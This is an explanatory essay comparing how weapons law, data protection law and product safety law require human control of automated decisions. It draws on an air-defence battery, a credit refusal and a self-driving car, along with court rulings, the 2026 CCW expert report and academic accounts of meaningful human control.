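# Conditions for human control of automated decisions in weapons law, data protection and product safety

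## Three bodies of law that require a person in control

An automated decision is a choice that a machine makes by applying rules or a statistical model to data, without a person considering the case first. Most are trivial, such as a thermostat turning on the heating. Others determine whether someone gets a loan, whether a missile launches or how hard a car brakes at 120 kilometres an hour, and for some of these the law requires that a person keep some control. These requirements appear in weapons law, which governs how armed forces fight, in data protection law, which governs what organisations do with information about people, and in product safety law, which governs what manufacturers may sell. The three developed separately, with different officials, courts and vocabularies, but they often set the same conditions, namely that the person have information, time, competence and the power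 to intervene.

Engineers and soldiers describe a person's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system senses something, chooses a response and acts. A person *in the loop* must approve the software's recommendation before the system can act. A person *on the loop* supervises a system that acts by itself, and can stop or correct it, so doing nothing amounts to consent. When people are *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene between sensing and action, though people still built the system, switched it on and perhaps fixed in advance where and for how long it may run.

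Whether a person is in the loop or on it is a poor guide to how much they influence decisions. A supervisor on the loop with a clear display and time to think may change far more outcomes than an operator who is formally in the loop but approves forty recommendations a minute. Partly for that reason, lawyers tend to use other terms. In civilian law, the usual term is "human oversight", which means that people monitor an automated system and can correct, override or stop it. In the weapons debate, campaigners, scholars and many states use "meaningful human control" for the degree of human control that they say any use of force requires. The word "overseer" covers the person who supervises in either setting, whether soldier, caseworker, driver or machine operator.

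### Three cases

Suppose an air-defence battery, which is a radar, a computer and a set of interceptor missiles, picks up an object 35 kilometres away and closing at 700 metres a second. In the 50 seconds before it arrives, the software has to work out whether the object is a missile, an airliner or a friendly aircraft, and either an operator or the software has to decide whether to fire. The crew can set the battery to wait for an operator to approve each launch, or to fire unless the operator objects. A wrong launch may bring down an airliner, and a failure to launch may let a warhead reach a town.

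The second case, an automated credit refusal, is less urgent. A woman applies for a loan on a lender's website. A model turns her income, payment history and other data into a score, the score falls below a threshold, and she receives a refusal within seconds. A clerk could have reviewed the file the next morning, but the lender leaves the clerk out to save money, or employs one who confirms refusals by the hundred. If anyone does oversee the decision, that person works for the lender, and the applicant may never learn what they did.

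The third case is a car driving itself on a motorway. The car steers, brakes and keeps its distance while the driver reads. When it reaches roadworks it cannot handle, it signals the driver to take over. Neither "in the loop" nor "on the loop" describes this driver well, because the driver is on call rather than really watching the car. The driver is also the only one of the three overseers who would be in any crash caused by a failed handover.

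### Weapons law

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, aims to limit suffering in war. It requires those who fight to distinguish civilians from military targets, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and to take precautions. Its main treaties are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their first Additional Protocol of 1977. They bind the states that joined them, and individual commanders and soldiers can be prosecuted for serious violations. None of these treaties has a clause on autonomous machines, but they were written on the assumption that people would make the decisions. Article 57 of the 1977 protocol addresses its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which at the time only people did.

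At meetings of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, states argue about whether that assumption is enough. The convention is a framework from 1980 with five protocols, each covering one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A treaty on autonomous weapons could become the sixth protocol. The convention's 128 states parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

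Between 2024 and 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch spent 30 days in formal session discussing what a future instrument might contain. It adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch summarised the report for states a few days later, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The experts characterised lethal autonomous weapon systems and affirmed that humanitarian law applies to them. They set out a requirement of "control and human judgement", which replaced the older phrase "human judgement and control", and explained how people exercise it. They added measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, because people must be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. They also included a part on responsibility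 and accountability.

Paragraph 25 of the report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", with no intervention by a human operating it. Aurel Sari called this definition a mixed success in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Earlier drafts referred to functionally integrated components. The final version requires only that they operate together, so in a network of sensors and launchers it may be hard to tell in advance which parts belong to the weapon. A remote sensor could therefore fall under the legal review that Article 36 of the 1977 protocol requires for new weapons.

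The report is not legally binding. Shortly before its adoption, according to another automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the elements create no new legal obligations and that control and human judgement are not a new standard beyond existing humanitarian law. Turkey opposes a treaty, but Panama, which wants one, also told the preparatory meeting a few days later that the elements were of course not binding. Panama complained that the report lacks practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, which is a large gap for anyone looking to Geneva for the conditions of control.

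Governments took different positions on a treaty at the same preparatory meeting. Austria held that another round of discussion would settle nothing and complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. South Africa and Switzerland wanted a clear negotiating mandate. Switzerland aimed for a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and non-binding parts. France could accept negotiations but offered to work towards any mandate that everyone would join. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It called human control important but wanted to leave the forms and methods to each state. India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising the technology. The United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as a critical advance, then asked for several more years to work out how existing law applies. China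 committed itself to fairly little by supporting further development of rules and a mandate acceptable to all.

By the end of October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol within 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, had suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. During the Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published its count of supporting governments in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service JURIST described the 98 a little more loosely, as states supporting a binding instrument or open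 to negotiating one.

They failed because the conference decides by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, Russia maintained that existing law already governs the technology, and the conference closed on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST reported that the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss foreign ministry statement that calls this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the Geneva Conventions, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate (ICRC, 2026). Both reactions are reasonable, because states have moved from listing elements to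 drafting an instrument but have not agreed to make it binding. Until they do, the crew of the air-defence battery remains subject to humanitarian law as it stood before the talks.

### Data protection law

Data protection law is much more developed. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and protects people whose personal data others process. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. In the credit case, the controller is the lender. A company that breaches people's rights under the GDPR can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

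Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that the article works as a general prohibition, although it reads like an individual right. The article allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises them. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the outcome.

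The article provides for human review at two points. The prohibition does not apply if someone with real influence reviews the case before the decision. Where an exception allows an automated decision, the safeguard is a person who reviews it afterwards at the applicant's request. The loop vocabulary has no good name for this later reviewer. It is difficult to determine how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being solely automated, but European data protection authorities have ruled out token involvement. Levitina reported that their guidelines call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result.

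The UK inherited Article 22 in its version of the GDPR, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Organisations may now automate significant decisions more freely, provided they inform the person affected and let them challenge the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

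California's approach is closer to consumer law. The state privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, such as lending, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must give notice before using it, explain it on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. A lender in California can therefore automate a decision unless the consumer objects, while under Article 22 it needs an exception before it starts.

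### Product safety law

Product safety law applies earlier, before any particular decision. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and aims to keep AI systems from harming people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Its Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, the categories for which the Act requires human oversight and other safeguards. The provider, which develops the system or places it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The deployer, which uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In the credit case, the company that built the scoring model might be the provider and the lender the deployer. The Act does not cover systems for exclusively military purposes, such as the air-defence battery.

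The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) places its main duties on manufacturers. Its safety requirements include a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines, such as self-driving warehouse vehicles, that lets a person receive warnings and stop the machine remotely. According to *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page on the compliance site cecheck-com.pages.dev, the regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027.

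UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, is the main instrument for the car on the motorway. Governments adopted it in 2020 and amended it in 2022 to allow speeds of up to 130 kilometres an hour. Under its type-approval system, a manufacturer must show an approval authority that the vehicle meets the technical requirements before selling it in a country that applies the regulation. The vehicle must give the driver a way to take back control and check that the driver is available to do so. National traffic law determines what the driver may do while the system is driving. The AI Act plays a limited role here because the EU lists vehicles among the products for which sector-specific law comes first.

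### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the European Union's digital laws. The package split into two strands, and only the AI strand has become law. It became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication, as the law firm White & Case noted in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

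Its main effect on Article 14 is delay. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, employment and law enforcement. The National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, the start moves back 12 months, from August 2027 to August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, objects to the summary that the EU simply delayed the Act, because the amendments rolled back nothing already in force and added two prohibited practices. The objection is right about the Act as a whole, but "delay" fairly describes what happened to human oversight in the high-risk categories.

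For machinery, the amendment changes more than dates. Lawmakers worried that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation would overlap if both applied to the same machine, so they moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Section B lists products that sector-specific law governs first. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, reports in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI will become part of the Machinery Regulation itself. A manufacturer whose AI performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when someone comes near, will look for its duties first in that regulation and then in the AI Act.

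The data protection changes, by contrast, were still a proposal in the summer of 2026. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour and a critic of the plan, the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban in Article 22 and make automated decisions easier. Governments seem to have been reluctant. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text from the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. That text was one of several drafts, and the presidency circulated another in May, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

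In March, national leaders asked for agreement on all the pending omnibus packages before the end of 2026, according to a progress note from the Council of the EU (2026). The text is still a proposal in the Council of the EU's (2026) mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament, dated 21 June. Until both institutions adopt a final version, Article 22 applies in its original wording. The woman whose loan application failed can therefore rely on it against the lender now, but the AI Act's oversight duties for the model that scored her do not begin until December 2027.

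## When a decision counts as automated

The loan applicant can rely on Article 22 only if no person seriously considered her file before the lender refused her. The lender can easily avoid the article by having a clerk confirm whatever the model produces and calling the decision human. Any law that covers only automated decisions has this weakness unless it also specifies how much a person must contribute.

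The UN experts' definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems has much the same weakness. Product safety law mostly avoids this weakness because its duties rarely depend on whether a person or a machine makes the final decision.

### "Based solely on automated processing"

The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR had long been a concern, according to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from the barristers' chambers Cloisters. On a literal reading, a single keystroke from a clerk would be enough to take a decision outside the article. The article also requires a decision about an individual, which was the harder condition in the EU court's first ruling on the article's scope, according to a 2023 commentary on the German legal blog Verfassungsblog.

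The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on credit scoring in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA to explain its data and erase what was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and an administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the CJEU.

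On 7 December 2023 the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA, the credit agency in the case, does not refuse loans itself, but the Wiesbaden court had found that lenders turned down applicants with insufficient scores in almost all cases. The CJEU's main reason was that, if only the lender's refusal counted, applicants would have to seek an explanation from the lender, which does not know how the agency calculated the score, while the agency would owe them none.

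The ruling closes one way of using a token human to avoid Article 22. A bank clerk who nearly always follows the agency's score does not make the process human, because the agency already made the decision when it produced the score. Oddly, whether the agency falls under Article 22 now depends on how its customers use the score. The court also did not say how closely a lender must follow the score to draw on it "strongly". A lender that follows it 98 times in 100 surely does, but one that treats it as one factor among five may not.

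The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had dealt with a more ordinary case of token human review in April 2023, when it ruled on claims that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, which in effect dismissed them. It said a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown how qualified the reviewers were or that anyone had spoken to the drivers first. The appeal court considered the human contribution little more than symbolic, so it treated the dismissals as solely automated.

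The Ola ruling, which was less about dismissal, concerned among other things a fraud score and an earnings profile that Ola used in allocating rides. The court treated these as automated decisions too. The Uber ruling matters more on the question of token human involvement, because it required Uber to prove that its reviewers did real work, not just that it had a review team on its organisation chart.

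The UK has since written a version of this test into statute. Under Article 22A of its GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament did not define "meaningful", but it required anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also make regulations saying that particular kinds of involvement do or do not count, so they could tighten or loosen the test without a new Act.

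California's definition is more concrete. The state's rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A clerk who confirms refusals without opening the files does not meet this test.

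California's rules have no equivalent of the SCHUFA ruling. An earlier draft covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the state privacy agency dropped that part in 2025. A decision therefore seems to fall outside the rules if the reviewer meets all three requirements for human involvement, even if they follow the score almost every time. In the EU, the score itself could count as an automated decision if reviewers followed it that often.

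### Paragraph 25 of the UN report

The expert group's definition starts with "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". An earlier version included the words "functionally integrated". On EJIL: Talk!, Sari illustrates the effect of removing them with the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the weapon under the earlier wording. Under the new wording, it is less clear whether the station is part of the weapon.

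One delegation had suggested "operating together" only as plainer language, according to a United Nations transcript, and the chair maintained that the meaning had not changed. Sari doubts that the meaning stayed the same. Engineers design a launcher and its missile to function together, but in a network the sensors that find and confirm a target may change from one attack to the next.

The next phrase in the definition is "capable of", though Britain had wanted to keep the shorter "can". Shortly before adoption, the chair, In den Bosch, stressed on the record that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, and that the group had considered and rejected wording based on its design purpose or primary function (United Nations transcript). A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the definition by labelling a weapon as defensive or as an aid to the operator. The definition also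 seems to cover the air-defence battery from the first section even when the crew has set it to wait for approval, since the battery could fire without them.

Sari worries that "capable" is too broad in a different way. Read literally, the word could cover a sensor or an analysis program merely because that system might one day feed data into an autonomous attack.

The system must be capable of all three functions in the phrase "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", so each added function is another place where a person might take part and so take the weapon outside the definition. In September 2025 the draft listed only selecting and engaging. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes whether to add "identify" as among the most debated issues of that session. The chair later put the word back. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that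 the chair also added a subparagraph to address the fear that the word would narrow the definition. In the December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), that subparagraph provides that a system still counts when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

The meaning of "select" is also unsettled. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes selection in military practice as a gradual process in which staff narrow down many candidates by applying one criterion after another. An operator might tell a weapon to look for a certain type of vehicle, and the weapon then finds a particular one. If choosing the type is part of selection, no existing weapon selects targets entirely by itself, and the definition risks covering no existing weapon. If only the final match counts, the definition works but leaves out most of what people contributed. Sari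 prefers to ask how the operator and the system divide the work.

Paragraph 25 makes an exception for a weapon that attacks a specific target, or a "specific group of targets", that people have chosen themselves. The chair gave the example of a particular formation that the personnel had identified. The exception does not apply if people choose only a category, such as enemy tanks, and the system determines which objects belong to it.

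Several governments objected to the exception on 31 August, in a session transcribed as United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ireland called it a loophole, because the longer a weapon searches and the further it travels, the less the operator's original judgement is worth. Bangladesh, Colombia and Panama preferred "group of specific targets", which would make clear that a person had chosen each one. South Korea thought the extra word was redundant in that position, and Spain insisted on the chair's word order. The chair's wording was kept, so a missile that picks out one tank from a column its crew has designated appears to fall outside the definition, even though no person chose that tank.

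The requirement that the weapon engage "in a way that results in loss of life" was added late. South Korea had asked for a similar requirement on 31 August. Panama objected that humanitarian law also protects civilians from injury and protects civilian objects, and that the term "lethal" has no basis in that law. The compromise keeps the phrase, but on the chair's reading it also covers capability, so a weapon that could kill meets the definition even when it only destroys an empty radar station.

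Under the remaining phrase, "without intervention by a human being operating the system", an intervention need not be informed or make any difference. Suppose a drone circles over a road, finds a truck, classifies it and aims, but cannot fire until an operator taps a screen. The operator has two seconds and a blurred image, and taps every time. On the ordinary meaning of the words, the operator has intervened, so the drone falls outside the definition.

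The word "capable" helps in some cases. If the tap is a setting that the crew can switch off, the drone is capable of attacking without it and should count. If the manufacturer has built the tap in, the drone probably does not count. The December 2025 draft was slightly better here because it referred to intervention "in the execution of these tasks", which tied the human input to identifying, selecting and engaging. The adopted phrase might cover an operator who only keeps the drone in the air, although that would be a strained reading.

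Other definitions have the same gap. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) defines these weapons by a period after activation in which they can apply force "without any additional human approval", so even a worthless approval counts as human approval. The US directive on autonomy in weapons, which Sari quotes, refers to engaging targets "without further intervention by an operator". States have not adopted Sari's approach, which would handle the drone better because the software does nearly all the work of finding and choosing the truck. AI that only recommends targets to people is also not covered, as SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted of an earlier draft.

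How much this matters depends on what the definition is for. In August the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft definition workable and the foundation for all the provisions that follow, including the requirement of human control. Having a token operator would then exempt a weapon from that requirement, which is the opposite of what most supporters of a treaty want. Humanitarian law would still bind whoever used the weapon. The wording is also not final. The chair called it a working characterization, and Turkey recorded its understanding that it leaves future understandings open. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticized how much Russia and the United States had weakened the report, but counted the definition among the report's positive elements. If states do negotiate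 a protocol, adding "meaningful" before "intervention" would deal with much of the problem, though they would then have to agree on what "meaningful" means.

### Categories of risk

The AI Act's main test for human oversight is whether a system is high-risk, which for the uses listed in Annex III depends on the purpose the provider intends. Credit scoring is on that list unless its purpose is to detect financial fraud. Article 14, which requires human oversight, applies whether the software sends out a credit refusal itself or passes a score to a clerk.

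An exception in Article 6(3) partly makes human influence relevant again. A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the outcome. A program that sorts loan applications by date would qualify. The exception never covers a system that profiles people, which includes scoring how likely someone is to repay a loan.

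The rules for machines and cars follow a similar pattern, although their scope depends more on autonomy. The Machinery Regulation's supervisory function is for mobile machines that work without an operator's constant interaction, and UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane for extended periods without further driver input. Adding a supervisor does not exempt the manufacturer from either regulation, since the rules themselves require a remote supervisor who can stop the warehouse vehicle and a driver who can take back control of the car.

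Under Article 22, a decision falls outside the special rule if a person really makes it, so a company that wants to avoid the rule has a reason to employ a reviewer, or to pretend that it does. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the reviewer is a safeguard that the company has to provide, so a sham reviewer does not take the company outside the Act and may put it in breach of its duties. Paragraph 25 combines the two approaches rather awkwardly, because it defines a class of weapons by the absence of human intervention and the report then requires human control and judgement over them. The two are compatible because people can exercise much of that control before the attack, but a person whose intervention would take a weapon out of the class cannot be the one who satisfies the requirement.

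### The credit refusal under each test

The table shows whether each civilian rule applies to four versions of the refusal. The Article 22 entries follow from the SCHUFA and Uber rulings, while the UK and California entries are readings of rules that courts have hardly begun to interpret.

| How the lender refuses | GDPR, Article 22 | UK, Article 22A | California | AI Act, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
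| Software refuses within seconds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clerk confirms refusals by the hundred | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely | Yes |
| A clerk studies each file but nearly always follows an outside agency's score | Yes, to the agency's score | Unsettled | Probably not | Yes |
| A clerk studies the file and often departs from the score | No | No | No | Yes |

The UK entry for the outside score is unsettled. The CJEU decided SCHUFA after the UK had left the EU, so UK courts may consider the ruling but need not follow it. The California column applies only if the state's privacy law covers the data. That law exempts personal information governed by federal financial privacy law, including much of what a bank collects in a loan application.

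Paragraph 25 does not apply to loans, but a legislature that borrowed its structure for lending would get different results. The rule would cover any software capable of refusing an applicant without a clerk, even when clerks carefully reviewed every file. A lender could avoid the rule by buying software that cannot send a refusal until someone clicks "confirm".

In the last row of the table, the applicant gets the attentive clerk that Article 22 is meant to encourage but loses the article's rights to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

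## Accounts of what makes human control effective

A clerk who studies a loan file has more control over the decision than one who confirms refusals by the hundred, but listing everything the second clerk lacks is harder. Since 2016, campaigners, philosophers, arms-control researchers and a mixed group of psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists have each tried to write such a list. They had different concerns, so one group's list may omit a condition that another considered essential.

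### Control over an attack

Article 36 (2016), a British NGO named after the rule on reviewing new weapons, explained the thinking behind "meaningful human control", a phrase it had coined. It started from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening, has no substantive control. The NGO used "meaningful" to mark the threshold between that person and one who really has control. Critics called the word vague, and the NGO replied that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states worked out the details.

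It proposed four key elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the outcome they want, the technology and the place where they will use it. People must exercise judgement and act in time, with some potential to intervene later. Finally, there must be accountability, which extends beyond the commander to those who produce the weapon and supply the information.

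Article 36 argued that, in environments of equal complexity, a commander has less control over a weapon that operates across a larger area or for a longer time. A commander can predict a weapon's effects only by knowing its surroundings, and that knowledge gets worse as the area grows and time passes. People move around, and the commander's own aims may change. The NGO admitted that this does not settle how much control is enough. Attacking a group of vehicles in a small, familiar area may be reasonable, but it is unclear how far the vehicles can spread out before a legal assessment becomes unreasonable. States had much the same problem in 2026, when they argued over the words "specific group of targets".

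SIPRI and the ICRC were more concerned with what a commander can do about such uncertainty. In their joint report, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, set two requirements for users: reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects, and judgement and intent in each specific attack. They sorted the practical measures into three groups:

- Controls on the weapon restrict its targets, its effects, and where and for how long it operates. They include mechanisms that shut it down if it malfunctions or leaves its limits.
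- Controls on the environment keep civilians away, for example with barriers, warnings or an exclusion zone for ships and aircraft.
- Controls through human-machine interaction let an operator supervise the weapon and override it or switch it off. The operator needs constant awareness of the situation and time to intervene.

These measures can partly compensate for one another. A ship's crew facing many incoming missiles cannot judge each one, so Boulanin and colleagues would put stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings. Limits also matter more if an enemy can jam the link to a remote operator. They are less adequate for weapons that attack people, because a soldier may surrender at any moment. Such weapons probably need human supervision in all circumstances. A 2019 workshop tested the idea on fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. No single combination suited all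 of them, although most foreseeable situations called for measures of all three types.

The report also deals better than paragraph 25 with operators whose role is only nominal. If an operator approves the software's choice of target without scrutiny, Boulanin and colleagues would regard the weapon as potentially an autonomous one that only appears to be remote-controlled.

### Tracking and tracing

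Neither list explains why its items amount to control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, looked for an explanation in the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with severe agoraphobia may know that he should go outside to help an injured stranger but be unable to, so his behaviour does not respond to the reason. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated autonomous systems as part of the process through which people act, and derived two necessary conditions for controlling such systems.

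The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or facts were different, the system would behave differently. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system can have a good record without meeting this condition. In one of their examples, an image classifier separates wolves from huskies without a mistake, but only because most of the wolf photographs have snow in the background. It would call a husky in the snow a wolf. A credit model could likewise produce good results for years by relying on something that merely correlates with the ability to repay.

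The relevant reasons can belong to designers, programmers or legislators rather than the operator, so a person does not always have to approve each attack shortly before it happens. Whether a system meets the tracking condition can also depend on its surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still meet the condition if it had a separate lane.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The choice that makes someone responsible may come well before the harm, as when a driver gets drunk and later causes a crash while unable to drive properly.

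Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an arrangement that fails this condition without anyone intending misuse. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will manage its use. The commanders accept responsibility but, with too little training, overestimate the weapon. No individual both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it. Something similar could happen on the motorway if the manufacturer knew that an automated car could not handle roadworks but the driver, who has to take over, did not.

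The tracking condition does not specify which reasons a system must respond to. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed the condition for cars that switch between human and automated driving. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that such a car may respond perfectly to immediate reasons to brake or merge but not to the driver's broader plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

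According to Baum and colleagues, *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp 2022) argues that a system should track the reasons that really count in favour of an action, whether or not they motivate anyone. This raises a further difficulty, because some of those reasons may apply to everybody, and tracking them would then not show whose reasons the system follows or who is responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that many reasons attach to roles, as when a professor has a duty to her own students. They accept that this works only where someone occupies such a role.

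The tracking and tracing conditions also do not require the human's aims to be good. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with humanitarian law and launches it anyway to gain an advantage, the weapon is under meaningful human control on this account, and the commander is to blame for an unlawful attack. This result is sensible for a theory of responsibility but poor for a theory of oversight, because oversight is supposed to prevent harm.

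### Four conditions for an overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, took reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They concluded that oversight is effective if and only if the person doing it has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first three together make someone morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

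Causal power is the ability to make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants it may be enough that staff can disregard the ranking. If a loan clerk finds a mistake, wants to correct it and enters an override, but the lender's software discards every override, she lacks only causal power.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. The knowledge need not be perfect. An air-defence operator may be alert, conscientious and able to cancel a launch, but if her screen labels an airliner as a missile, she has no reason to cancel.

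Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job that may be so dull that anyone's mind would wander. A supervisor whose mind wanders also soon loses track of the vehicles, so the example combines a failure of self-control with a failure of awareness. A clearer example is an operator who recognises the airliner, knows that the cancel button works and wants to press it, but freezes.

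Someone with fitting intentions wants to reduce risks while giving suitable weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions might have the necessary knowledge and power but use them to mark down applicants of colour. A clerk who could find the mistakes in a file may not look for them because her bonus depends on speed.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not list competence as a separate condition, because a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, and their other conditions already cover both. They do not list time either, but they discuss time pressure as something that can undermine the conditions. An overseer may not be able to understand a warning in a few seconds, or even reach the button in a fraction of a second.

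### The lists compared

The table sets the four accounts side by side. Some entries are approximate, because the accounts divide the subject differently.

| Condition | Article 36 | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Boulanin and colleagues | Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Accurate information, transparent technology | Part of tracing | Understanding of weapon and surroundings | Epistemic access |
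| Time | Timely judgement and intervention | Not a separate condition | Time to intervene | Implied |
| Competence | Implied | Part of tracing | Trained and capable users | Implied, with self-control |
| Power to intervene | Potential for timely intervention | Not always necessary during operation | Override and deactivation | Causal power |
| Limits set before use | Bounded area and duration | One way to achieve tracking | Controls on weapon and environment | Not a separate condition |
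| Responsibility | Accountability | Tracing | A reason for requiring human judgement | Follows from power, knowledge and self-control |
| Good motives | Not stated | Not required | Not stated | Fitting intentions |

The conditions in the first six rows are the easiest to turn into legal duties. Information and time overlap, but an overseer can have one without the other. An air-defence crew might get an accurate radar picture only two seconds before impact, or have a full minute but an inaccurate picture. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and says that a person in the loop has no meaningful control if they get the wrong evidence or arrive after the change that matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking a person after an irreversible action as notification rather than control.

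Many accounts of human control only imply that people need enough time to exercise it. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) cites a definition of meaningful human control that explicitly requires informed choices within an adequate time. The AI Act leaves this requirement implicit. It says overseers must be able to understand the system and stop it, among other things, but sets no minimum time for either.

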